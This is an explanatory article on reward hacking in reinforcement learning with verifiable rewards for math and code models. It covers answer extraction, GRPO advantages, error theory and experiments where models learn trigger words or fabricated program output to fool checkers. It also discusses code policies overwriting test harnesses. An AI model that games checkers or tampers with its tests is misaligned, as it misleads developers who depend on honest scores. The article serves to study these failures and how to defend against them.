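# Reward hacking through answer format and output protocol in reinforcement learning for math and code models

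## How a model's text becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes a response, a program accepts or rejects it, and the training algorithm makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to the training recipe of Tülu 3, a family of open models, and attributes the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The method is appealing because checking answers with a program costs little and needs no human annotator.

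The program works only from the response text, either checking one or two agreed places for a final answer or extracting a piece of code and running it. A model can therefore earn more reward by solving more problems or by writing its output in a form that the program accepts more often. With gains from form, a model may start to put its right answers where the program looks, or it may find an output that the program accepts although it contains no right answer. Researchers often discuss such gains as reward hacking, which roughly means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, but that label is too broad to distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how the program turns text into reward.

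### One problem through the loop

The *Quickstart* guide for verl, an open-source training library, uses an example from GSM8K, a collection of elementary-school word problems. Katy makes coffee from teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 7:13, and she uses 120 teaspoons and cups in all. Sugar makes up 7 of every 20 parts, so she uses 42 teaspoons of sugar. The solution in the dataset ends with `#### 42`, and the software takes the number after the hash signs as its answer key.

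The software first turns the question into a prompt, which usually includes a request to format the answer in a certain way. For example, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, asked their models to "output the final answer after '####'". The other common convention for marking the final answer is `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a box around the answer.

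The prompt then goes into the model's chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. The template can add its own format request. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, points out that the default system message of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model, includes a request for a boxed answer even when the experimenter's prompt does not.

The policy, which is the model in training, writes several responses to the same prompt, and they differ because sampling is random. Chang and colleagues drew eight per prompt. Each response is decoded from tokens into text. According to verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, a scoring function then receives this text together with the key. This function, the checker, can be a language model acting as a judge, but for math it is usually a short program that extracts the answer, normalises it and compares it with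 the key.

The first step is to extract the answer from the response. The extractor in verl uses a regular expression, a search pattern for text, to find four hash signs and the number after them. A response that ends "So Katy used 42 teaspoons of sugar" contains the right answer but no hash signs, so the extractor returns nothing. The GSM8K reward code in Oumi, another open-source library, has a "strict" method and a "flexible" one that falls back on the last number in the text. The flexible method returns 42 for the same sentence. A strict reader accepts only the required convention, while a lenient reader also accepts answers stated in other ways.

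Normalisation removes differences that do not change the value, such as spaces, thousands separators, currency signs or LaTeX commands. The checker then compares the result with the answer key as strings, numbers or algebraic expressions. The type of comparison can change the reward, because 1/2 and 0.5 are equal as numbers but different as strings. In TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, the math reward tests for symbolic equivalence if the optional package Math-Verify is installed. Otherwise, it trims the whitespace and compares strings, so the same response can earn a reward on one machine and nothing on another.

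The final reward is a single number. In verl's guide, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect answer or a response with no extractable answer. If the correct answer is 42, a response that gives it in a plain sentence the extractor misses therefore gets 0, the same as a response that answers 57. The first response is a false negative, a correct response that gets no reward. A false positive is an incorrect response that gets the reward. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while the tests that grade code err mostly by accepting incorrect programs.

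The process is similar for code. The policy writes a response containing a code block, software extracts the block, and a test harness runs the code against a set of tests and reports pass or fail. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained on 17,000 contest problems, where a program had to pass hidden tests of correctness and speed, and on 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, where the repaired code had to pass all the unit tests. Such tests only sample what a correct program must do, so a wrong program that passes all of them still earns the full reward. Good tests also take work to make. For a further set of problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, contest sites that do not publish their tests, the team had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. They then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests and kept the tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

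### From rewards to an update

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO has no fixed standard for a good reward. It compares each response with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. If a group has G responses, and their rewards have the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, the advantage of response i, which earned the reward rᵢ, is

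$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Each update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the response receives the same advantage, from the first word of the reasoning to the closing brace of the boxed answer. The algorithm also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and it adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model.

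Suppose the prompt for Katy's problem asks for the answer in a box, and the policy writes eight responses. Four reach the correct answer, 42, but only two of them box it, while the other two state it in a sentence. The remaining four are wrong. A checker that reads only the box gives the two boxed correct answers a reward of 1 and the other six responses 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The two rewarded responses therefore get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54.) The table compares this checker with one that also reads answers in the text.

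| Responses | Reward, box only | Advantage, box only | Reward, box or text | Advantage, box or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, boxed | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 right, in a sentence | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

With the box-only checker, the update pushes down each of the two correct derivations that lack a box as hard as each of the four incorrect ones. Correct responses get +1.73 with the box and −0.58 without it, so the policy receives a strong signal about format as well as a signal about arithmetic.

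When the policy already solves the sugar and water problem every time, the reward gives a signal only about format. If all eight responses are correct but only one puts its answer in a box, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so the formula gives no training signal. The accuracy reward alone therefore cannot teach a convention that the base model (the model before this training) never follows. For example, if the grader only accepts boxed answers and none of the eight responses in a group uses a box, all eight get zero, even if their answers are right. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a recipe for training general reasoning that begins with math, filters out groups with equal rewards and keeps only those with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

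### DeepSeek-R1 and the format reward

A designer can get around this by paying for format separately, and the best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained directly from a base model without first showing it worked examples. Their prompt template told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward had two parts, which the team added with equal weight:

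$$\text{Reward}_{\text{rule}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward was 1 if a math answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Responses that enclosed their reasoning in the tags received the format reward, whose stated purpose was to make the reasoning easy to find and study. The accuracy reward also depended on format, because the rules could compare a math answer with the reference only if it appeared in a specified form, such as a box.

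If correctness and format are each worth one point, a wrong answer with the tags earns as much as a right answer without them. This matters mainly early in training, because once every response in a group has the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group mean.

Other reward schemes give less credit for format, or none. One of the scoring rules in verl's documentation gives 1 point for a correct GSM8K answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. A reward function in *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, part of an NVIDIA training library, gives the format check a default weight of 0.1. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the format reward on the grounds that it can hinder exploration. Even without a format reward, a checker that recognizes only one answer format still rewards that format indirectly.

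GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so even a format bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, but four have the right format. Four rewards are 0.1 and four are 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in a group that is half right. On problems the policy cannot yet solve, the bonus therefore affects training as strongly as correctness does elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division by the standard deviation. Under that variant, the same responses would get advantages of +0.05 and −0.05, so the bonus would stay small, as its designer intended.

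Guo and colleagues chose rules over a learned reward model, a neural network that scores responses, largely to avoid reward hacking. They observed that these models become exploitable during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes computing power and complicates the whole process. They regarded the rules as reliable for mathematics and code, but used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They limited these models to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage because longer training with them could lead to hacking.

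Many were confident that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would resist reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that presents RLVR as nearly eliminating reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. They also cite PRIME, a training method whose developers called exact matching unhackable. Such claims are understandable, because a learned reward model responds to whatever correlated with good answers in its training data, including length, tone and confident phrasing, while an exact comparison with a reference answer such as 42 is unaffected by these features.

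This argument is largely right about the comparison step, at least when the answer could be any number, but it is weaker for multiple choice. Guo and colleagues also trained on 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, where a random guess earns the full reward between one-eighth and one-quarter of the time. Exact comparison also doesn't protect the rest of the loop, where Gupta and Joshi locate errors in the reference answers, in the extraction and configuration, in the checker or test suite itself, and in any access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings.

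### Accuracy as a product

Developers usually measure progress with the same kind of extractor that they train with, and the measured accuracy inherits its limits. Chang and colleagues write it as a product:

accuracy = extraction rate × correctness among extracted answers

The extraction rate is the share of responses in which the extractor finds any answer, right or wrong. A model might answer 100 problems, get 70 right, and box half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. An extractor that reads only boxed answers would find 50 answers, 35 of them correct, and the measured accuracy would be 35%. If training then taught the model to box every answer but changed nothing else, the extractor would find all 100, and the measured accuracy would double to 70% even though the answers were the same.

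One of the training runs by Chang and colleagues comes close to this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model, for 100 steps with a reward for answers after `####`, and tested it on 1,319 GSM8K questions before and after. Their strict reader extracted an answer from 1,109 responses (84.1%) before training and 1,315 (99.7%) after. It counted 1,025 correct answers before training (77.7% accuracy) and 1,208 after (91.6%). Among the extracted answers, the share that were correct fell slightly, from 92.4% to 91.9%. They also ran Math-Verify on the same outputs as a lenient reader that searches the whole response, and it counted 1,208 correct responses both before and after training.

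Before training, the strict reader missed 210 responses. In 150 of them, the model had followed the instruction to write the hash signs and an amount, but had put a currency sign before the number, which the reader's pattern did not allow. A low extraction rate can therefore result from a defect in the extractor as easily as from the model's failure to follow the instruction. Training fixed the problem by changing the model's output, and the strict reader could then read every answer that followed the hash signs.

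The answers may have changed even though the two totals are equal, because the 1,208 questions need not be the same ones both times. Chang and colleagues give a 95% interval of −1.2 to +1.2 percentage points for the change that Math-Verify measured, which leaves room for a small gain or loss. Math-Verify also reads answers automatically and makes errors of its own. Chang and colleagues describe the product as an accounting device and warn against interpreting it causally. Correctness among extracted answers depends on which answers the extractor finds, so it can change when the model's mathematics has not. In this run, the extractor found a net 206 more answers and a net 183 more correct ones. That ratio, 89%, was low enough to reduce correctness among extracted answers slightly.

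Benchmarks far from the training data can show the same effect. Lyu gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. The base model ends by stating in words that option B is correct, while the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only the box marks only the trained model correct. Rescoring both models' outputs with a single, more tolerant extractor can show how much of a reported gain came from this difference in format.

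### Which of these is reward hacking?

The idea of reward hacking is older than RLVR. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for finishing. The designers had assumed that points would reflect progress in the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the course, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines reward hacking as the exploitation of gaps in a misspecified reward function. In its experiments, more capable agents often scored higher than less capable ones on the proxy reward, which is what the program measures, but lower on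 the true reward, which is what the designers want.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* formally defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. If the learner can adopt any randomised policy, this condition holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant. If its policies are restricted, useful unhackable pairs can exist. An imperfect checker is therefore usually hackable in principle, and the practical question is whether training reaches the policies that exploit it.

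Applying the definition to math models requires deciding what the true reward is. People usually choose the correctness of the final answer that the response commits to, but Gupta and Joshi stress that this is a choice. Someone who wants valid reasoning would also count a lucky guess, or a right answer from a faulty derivation, as a false positive.

With the usual choice of true reward, a model that learns to put right answers in the required place has not hacked its reward, because the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays the same. The model has also done what the prompt asked, and if another program has to read the answer, it has become better at following instructions in a way that matters. The harm comes when someone takes the higher score as evidence of better mathematics, so this is mainly a measurement problem. Rereading stored outputs is often enough to expose it.

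Training can also make correct reasoning less likely when the right answer earns no reward, as the worked example showed, and the model can keep using the format it learned when a prompt asks for a different one. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the boxed-answer format in five runs, then asked for answers after `####`. Before training, 95% of responses followed that instruction. After training, the share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four runs and rose slightly in the fifth.

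Rewarding wrong or empty answers fits the definition of reward hacking because the reward rises while correctness stays the same or falls, as in the boat example. Gupta and Joshi report that some language-model judges can approve a response containing only a colon. Rule-based checkers can make similar errors, sometimes because of a rule meant to make grading fairer. For example, an extractor that falls back on the last number in the text credits right answers written in plain sentences, but it may also reward a response that reaches no conclusion and happens to end on the right number. To find such cases, an investigator needs an independent judgement of whether each rewarded answer is correct, because rechecking the format will not reveal them.

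Partial credit for format is a borderline case. If a designer chooses to give 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, the checker makes no error when it awards the 0.1. The bonus is a shaping reward, which rewards steps on the way to the goal. DeepMind (2020) warns that shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they have a particular mathematical form, and gives the targets in CoastRunners as the example. A policy that settles for well-formatted wrong answers collects the shaping reward without reaching the goal, as the boat in that game did when it kept hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

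Altering the grading program also fits the definition of reward hacking, but it is a different kind of hack from finding an output that an intact checker wrongly accepts. A math policy that only returns text to a separate scoring function cannot do this, but a code policy may be able to if its program runs in the same environment as the test harness and can overwrite the tests or the reported result. Better tests do not solve this, because passing a harness that the policy has rewritten is no evidence that the code works. The remedy is to keep the grader out of the policy's reach. A record of what the submitted program did while it ran can provide evidence of tampering.

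## What theory predicts a model will exploit

The simplest theory of an imperfect checker treats its errors as random, so that it rejects a fixed share of right answers and accepts a fixed share of wrong ones, whatever the responses look like. Under that assumption, one number predicts whether training improves the policy. Errors in reading an answer's format usually break the assumption because they depend on the format, which the policy can change.

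### Random errors and the index J

The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the checker rewards a wrong response. The false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that it gives a right response nothing. A right response therefore earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between the two is Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is negative if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

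Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to training with GRPO. Suppose the policy answers a problem wrongly with probability p. Its average reward is then

$$q = (1-p)(1-\text{FNR}) + p\,\text{FPR} = (1-\text{FNR}) - Jp$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation in GRPO's formula is σ = √(q(1 − q)), so the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{(1-\text{FNR}) - q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

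The gap between them is J/σ. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by σ, has a gap of J, so random errors shrink its learning signal to J times its error-free size.

For example, the policy gets half of its answers to Katy's sugar problem right, so p = 0.5, and a perfect checker gives right answers an average advantage of +1 and wrong answers −1. Suppose the checker instead rejects half of the right answers at random and accepts no wrong ones, so FNR is 0.5, FPR is 0 and J is 0.5. The average reward is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so right answers get 0.5 × 0.5/0.433, or about +0.58, and wrong answers get −0.58. The update still pushes the policy toward right answers, but only a little over half as strongly as with a perfect checker.

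Over many small steps with learning rate η, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. Wrong answers eventually disappear if J is above zero and come to dominate if it is below zero, and nothing changes systematically if it is zero. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate" because the checker's errors slow training but don't change where it ends. They estimate that training with a checker whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. If p is exactly 1, no value of J helps, because the policy never writes a right answer to reward.

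The derivation treats each problem separately, replaces random samples with their averages, and leaves out the penalty for moving away from a reference model. With that penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J then leaves more wrong answers at the end of training, so random errors affect the final result as well as the speed of training.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, without the penalty, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems with the unflipped tests. The model solved about 12.8% of these problems before training.

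| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. In the conference version, Rad and colleagues added a test on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and PPO, an older training algorithm. Accuracy rose from about 24% to 63–64% when J was positive, barely changed when J was close to zero, and fell to 1–3% when J was negative.

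The fall in the last row of the table is steeper than expected for a J of −0.1. Rad and colleagues attribute this to responses that exceed the length limit. The software gives these responses no reward, which adds false negatives and lowers the effective J.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because σ differs. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 for the checker with only false negatives and 0.7 for the one with only false positives. Under the same theory, the checker without false negatives has the advantage late in training, so a longer run might reverse the order. The evidence on this point conflicts. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error in training on GSM8K and found false negatives more damaging, according to a later summary in *Optimistic Verifiers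 Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026).

It is also unclear whether more training closes the gap. Rad and colleagues do not establish where their curves would have settled. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used more computing power to sample more responses per prompt, and the accuracy gap persisted. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math benchmark with the rewards of 40% of the questions flipped, against 75.9% with none flipped. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee that training will succeed, even when the errors are random.

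### Errors that depend on the response

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if it depends only on whether the response is right. A systematic error depends on some property of the problem or the response, such as a word, a layout or a language. Random errors have the same rates throughout training, while the rates of systematic errors change as the policy produces the property more or less often. Extraction errors are rarely random. For example, an extractor that reads only boxed answers rejects right answers only when they aren't boxed.

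In the original version of Katy's problem, the checker also rejected half of the right answers, namely the two without a box. J was again 0.5, and the average advantage of right answers was again +0.58, but boxed answers got +1.73 and answers in a sentence got −0.58. A policy can learn from that difference to use the box. As it does, the false negatives disappear and J rises to 1.

False positives move J the other way. Suppose the checker accepts all four right answers and also two of the four wrong ones, because those two contain a certain word. J is again 0.5. Each of the six rewarded responses gets an advantage of +0.58, and each of the other two gets −1.73. The average advantage of the wrong answers is −0.58, so the theory of random errors predicts progress. But a wrong answer with the word gets the same advantage as a right answer. As such answers replace the other wrong ones, FPR rises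 towards 1 and J falls towards 0. Once the checker rewards every response, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Because exploitability depends on the policy as well as the checker, auditing the checker alone cannot establish that an error is exploitable.

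### Planted triggers in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting errors in a checker that otherwise graded perfectly. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and to box the result. A generator supplied new problems at every step, and because the team had the exact answers, they could record the true error rates during training. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 problems per step. After training, they tested each model on 500 new problems. The table gives pass@1, the share of sampled responses that were right.

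| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
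| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The base models' figures come from sampling at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, which makes sampling less random, the untrained Qwen model solved 53.3%, so part of each gain over the first row may reflect more consistent output.

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed training, although OLMo still ended 13.5 points short when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50 and training stalled. Training also plateaued with "Certainly" as the trigger word. With "python" as the trigger, the Qwen model solved only 4.0% of problems even with 16 attempts at each, against 86.2% for its base model.

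The two words had such different effects because the model learned a different style of response with each. With "Certainly", it wrote the word and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by supposed output containing an arbitrary number. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it reported about −33.05. At the start of training, an ordinary attempt earned the reward about one time in five, while a response with the trigger always earned it. The update therefore favoured invented output over actual arithmetic, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

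Egashira and colleagues measure how well a trigger goes with right answers by its conditional advantage. They grade the responses with the perfect checker, compute each response's advantage A* from those grades, and average A* over the responses that contain the trigger t:

$$C(t) = \operatorname{mean}\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\}$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than others to the same problem. To see whether this predicts the outcome, the team looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the base model's responses. They trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

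| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

A phrase associated with correct answers spread whether it was common or rare at the start, and training reached a plateau. A phrase associated with wrong answers caused collapse if it was common at the start. If it was rare, it faded before it could do harm, because correct answers without it also earned rewards. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt and gave no answer.

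The damage in these four runs does not follow the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, although Gupta and Joshi summarise the result that way. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but do not propose multiplying them. The products for the two negative phrases are both close to −0.01 or −0.02, yet one run finished with the highest reward of the four and the other with almost none. Initial frequency seems to act more like a threshold that determines whether a harmful trigger survives long enough to spread.

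Several variations show what makes a trigger exploitable:

- **Payment rate.** When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, the policies ignored it and trained almost normally. At 80%, the trigger delayed training severely, and the Qwen run began to collapse before recovering after about step 100. Paying half the time made "Certainly" and the near misses less harmful but did not neutralise them.
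- **Reach.** An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. Near misses harmed it more than the base models, and most of those runs collapsed.
- **Precision.** A checker that accepted any response within a narrow range of lengths mostly caused delay, because the policies found the range hard to hit. The errors did more harm when the range lay near 300, the usual length of a response after error-free training.
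- **Direction.** Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer covers half the range and starts with a lower FPR. It nevertheless led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, probably because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

In the last comparison, the checker with fewer errors at the start did more damage, so an audit that reports a single error rate can mislead. The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, the experimenters chose the triggers and used only one kind of arithmetic. The results show what training does with a trigger once it exists, but not how often the checkers in use contain one or how often a policy would find it.

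### Learning around false negatives

The same experiments explain why a strict answer format usually does little lasting harm. When the checker rejected correct answers containing `\[`, a common LaTeX marker for a displayed equation, the models stopped writing the marker and then learned the arithmetic. Dropping the marker was only format compliance, because wrong answers still earned no reward.

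Egashira and colleagues tested a more extreme case, a checker that rejected every response in English. The false negative rate (FNR) began close to 1, so the models had almost no reward to learn from. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repetitive words that caused the language-detection software to misclassify its responses. Both models got correct answers accepted, but only Qwen followed the apparent rule against English.

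The policy can escape a checker's errors only if the checker accepts some right answers. If it rejects every answer to one type of problem, the policy gets no useful signal on those problems, no matter how it writes its answers. Errors can also interact in odd ways. When "Certainly" was the trigger and English was forbidden, Qwen switched to Chinese, which suppressed the trigger, and its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

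The team also tried replacing the faulty checker with the perfect one on some steps. When they did this once every 10 steps, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, though more slowly, and recovered when the perfect checker graded every second step. In most cases, the policies learned to include the trigger alongside correct work. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so all of the useful training signal came from the perfect checker. A model trained this way can score well on an accuracy test and still produce the trigger that the faulty checker rewarded.

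### How accepted errors grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed the competition between right answers and accepted errors in general terms. They assume a fixed checker with no false negatives and a policy that follows the exact gradient of the average reward, without sampling noise. Each response is right (G), wrong but accepted (H) or rejected (N). Let p be the probability of acceptance and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For each group, let s be the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that group more likely. Then

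$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets covers side effects of learning. It is positive when the change that makes right answers more likely than rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so a larger share of accepted errors tends to make that share grow further, though a negative first term can outweigh this effect.

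In simulations with a simple policy, the outcome depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout. J was positive in every case, so its sign did not predict whether correctness would fall. A checker without false negatives has a positive J as long as it rejects any wrong answers.

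Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor that sees only the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients from training cannot tell whether any accepted responses are wrong. Two definitions of correctness can agree on every rejected response and differ only on accepted ones, and everything the monitor sees would be identical under both. The proof does not rule out detection by someone with outside knowledge, such as a person who checks the sums by hand.

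In their experiment with a language model, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, much like an extractor that reads too little of the answer. Every prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The team then audited some accepted responses for true correctness and used those labels to steer the updates away from errors. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

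The setup made hacking easy to learn because 30% of the worked examples shown to the model before reinforcement learning were copied hints. The result confirms that GRPO can amplify a hack that a model already knows, but gives little evidence about how models discover one.

### How accepted errors spread between problems

A policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so a reward on one problem changes its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with 101,706 parameters answered 64 multiplication problems, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. The checker accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer per problem. The team varied how many problems shared the same planted wrong answer, which left the false positive rate unchanged.

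In theory, none of this should matter. If training reaches the exact optimum of the reward minus a penalty of strength β for leaving the base model, the probability of each response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

All accepted responses get the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The ratio of accepted wrong answers to right answers therefore stays as it was in the base model, which would mean that training preserves existing hacks without amplifying them.

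Ordinary training did not match this prediction. Of the probability the base model gave to accepted answers, about 12.8% was on wrong ones. After training, this share was 2.5% when each problem had its own planted answer and 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on whether the problems shared a planted answer.

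Training on a problem that accepts a given wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer in general, and training on a problem that rejects it makes the model less likely to. In the simplest case, where the answer is equally likely on every problem, it becomes more common if the fraction of problems that accept it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. An answer accepted on 75% of problems would therefore become more common while the policy passes 50% and less common once it passes 80%. The base models did not meet these conditions, so the rule predicts only a tendency.

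The size of the effect also depended on the training settings. The ten runs averaged 16.0% but ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median below the starting value. The result was much clearer with GRPO and eight sampled responses per problem, where the shared error gained 66 percentage points. Even errors confined to a single problem grew at the two highest learning rates with the standard optimizer.

The most useful experiment for someone repairing a checker compared two fixes that removed the same number of accepted errors. One removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one problem each. At the learning rate set by the team's selection rule, removing the shared answer gave 98.7% true accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the other fix. At three times that rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

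By this reasoning, a checker that accepts an empty box on every problem is more dangerous than an answer key with scattered mistakes, but this extension is untested. In the experiment, a shared error had to be the same two digits, and the team had planted it through the base model's training data. Nobody has yet measured the relevant quantities for a full-sized language model and its checker.

### Seven degraded checkers

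Arunkumar and colleagues studied the kinds of shortcut developers take when they build a checker, rather than planted words. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that determined the decision. A program could compute the true reasons for all 124,416 possible requests, so the team could score each explanation exactly. They chose this task because they assumed that checkers for math and code are already exact, but the errors Gupta and Joshi describe contradict that assumption.

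Training ran for 150 steps against each faulty checker. The true score started at 0.731, and it reached 0.838 in one run with exact rewards and 0.905 in another.

| Checker | What it gets wrong | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous reasons | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores superfluous reasons | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons altogether | 0.714 |
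| Extraction noise, 5% | Misreads which features the text cites | 0.821 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | The same, more often | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | The same, more often still | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | Reads the citations with a model | 0.865 |

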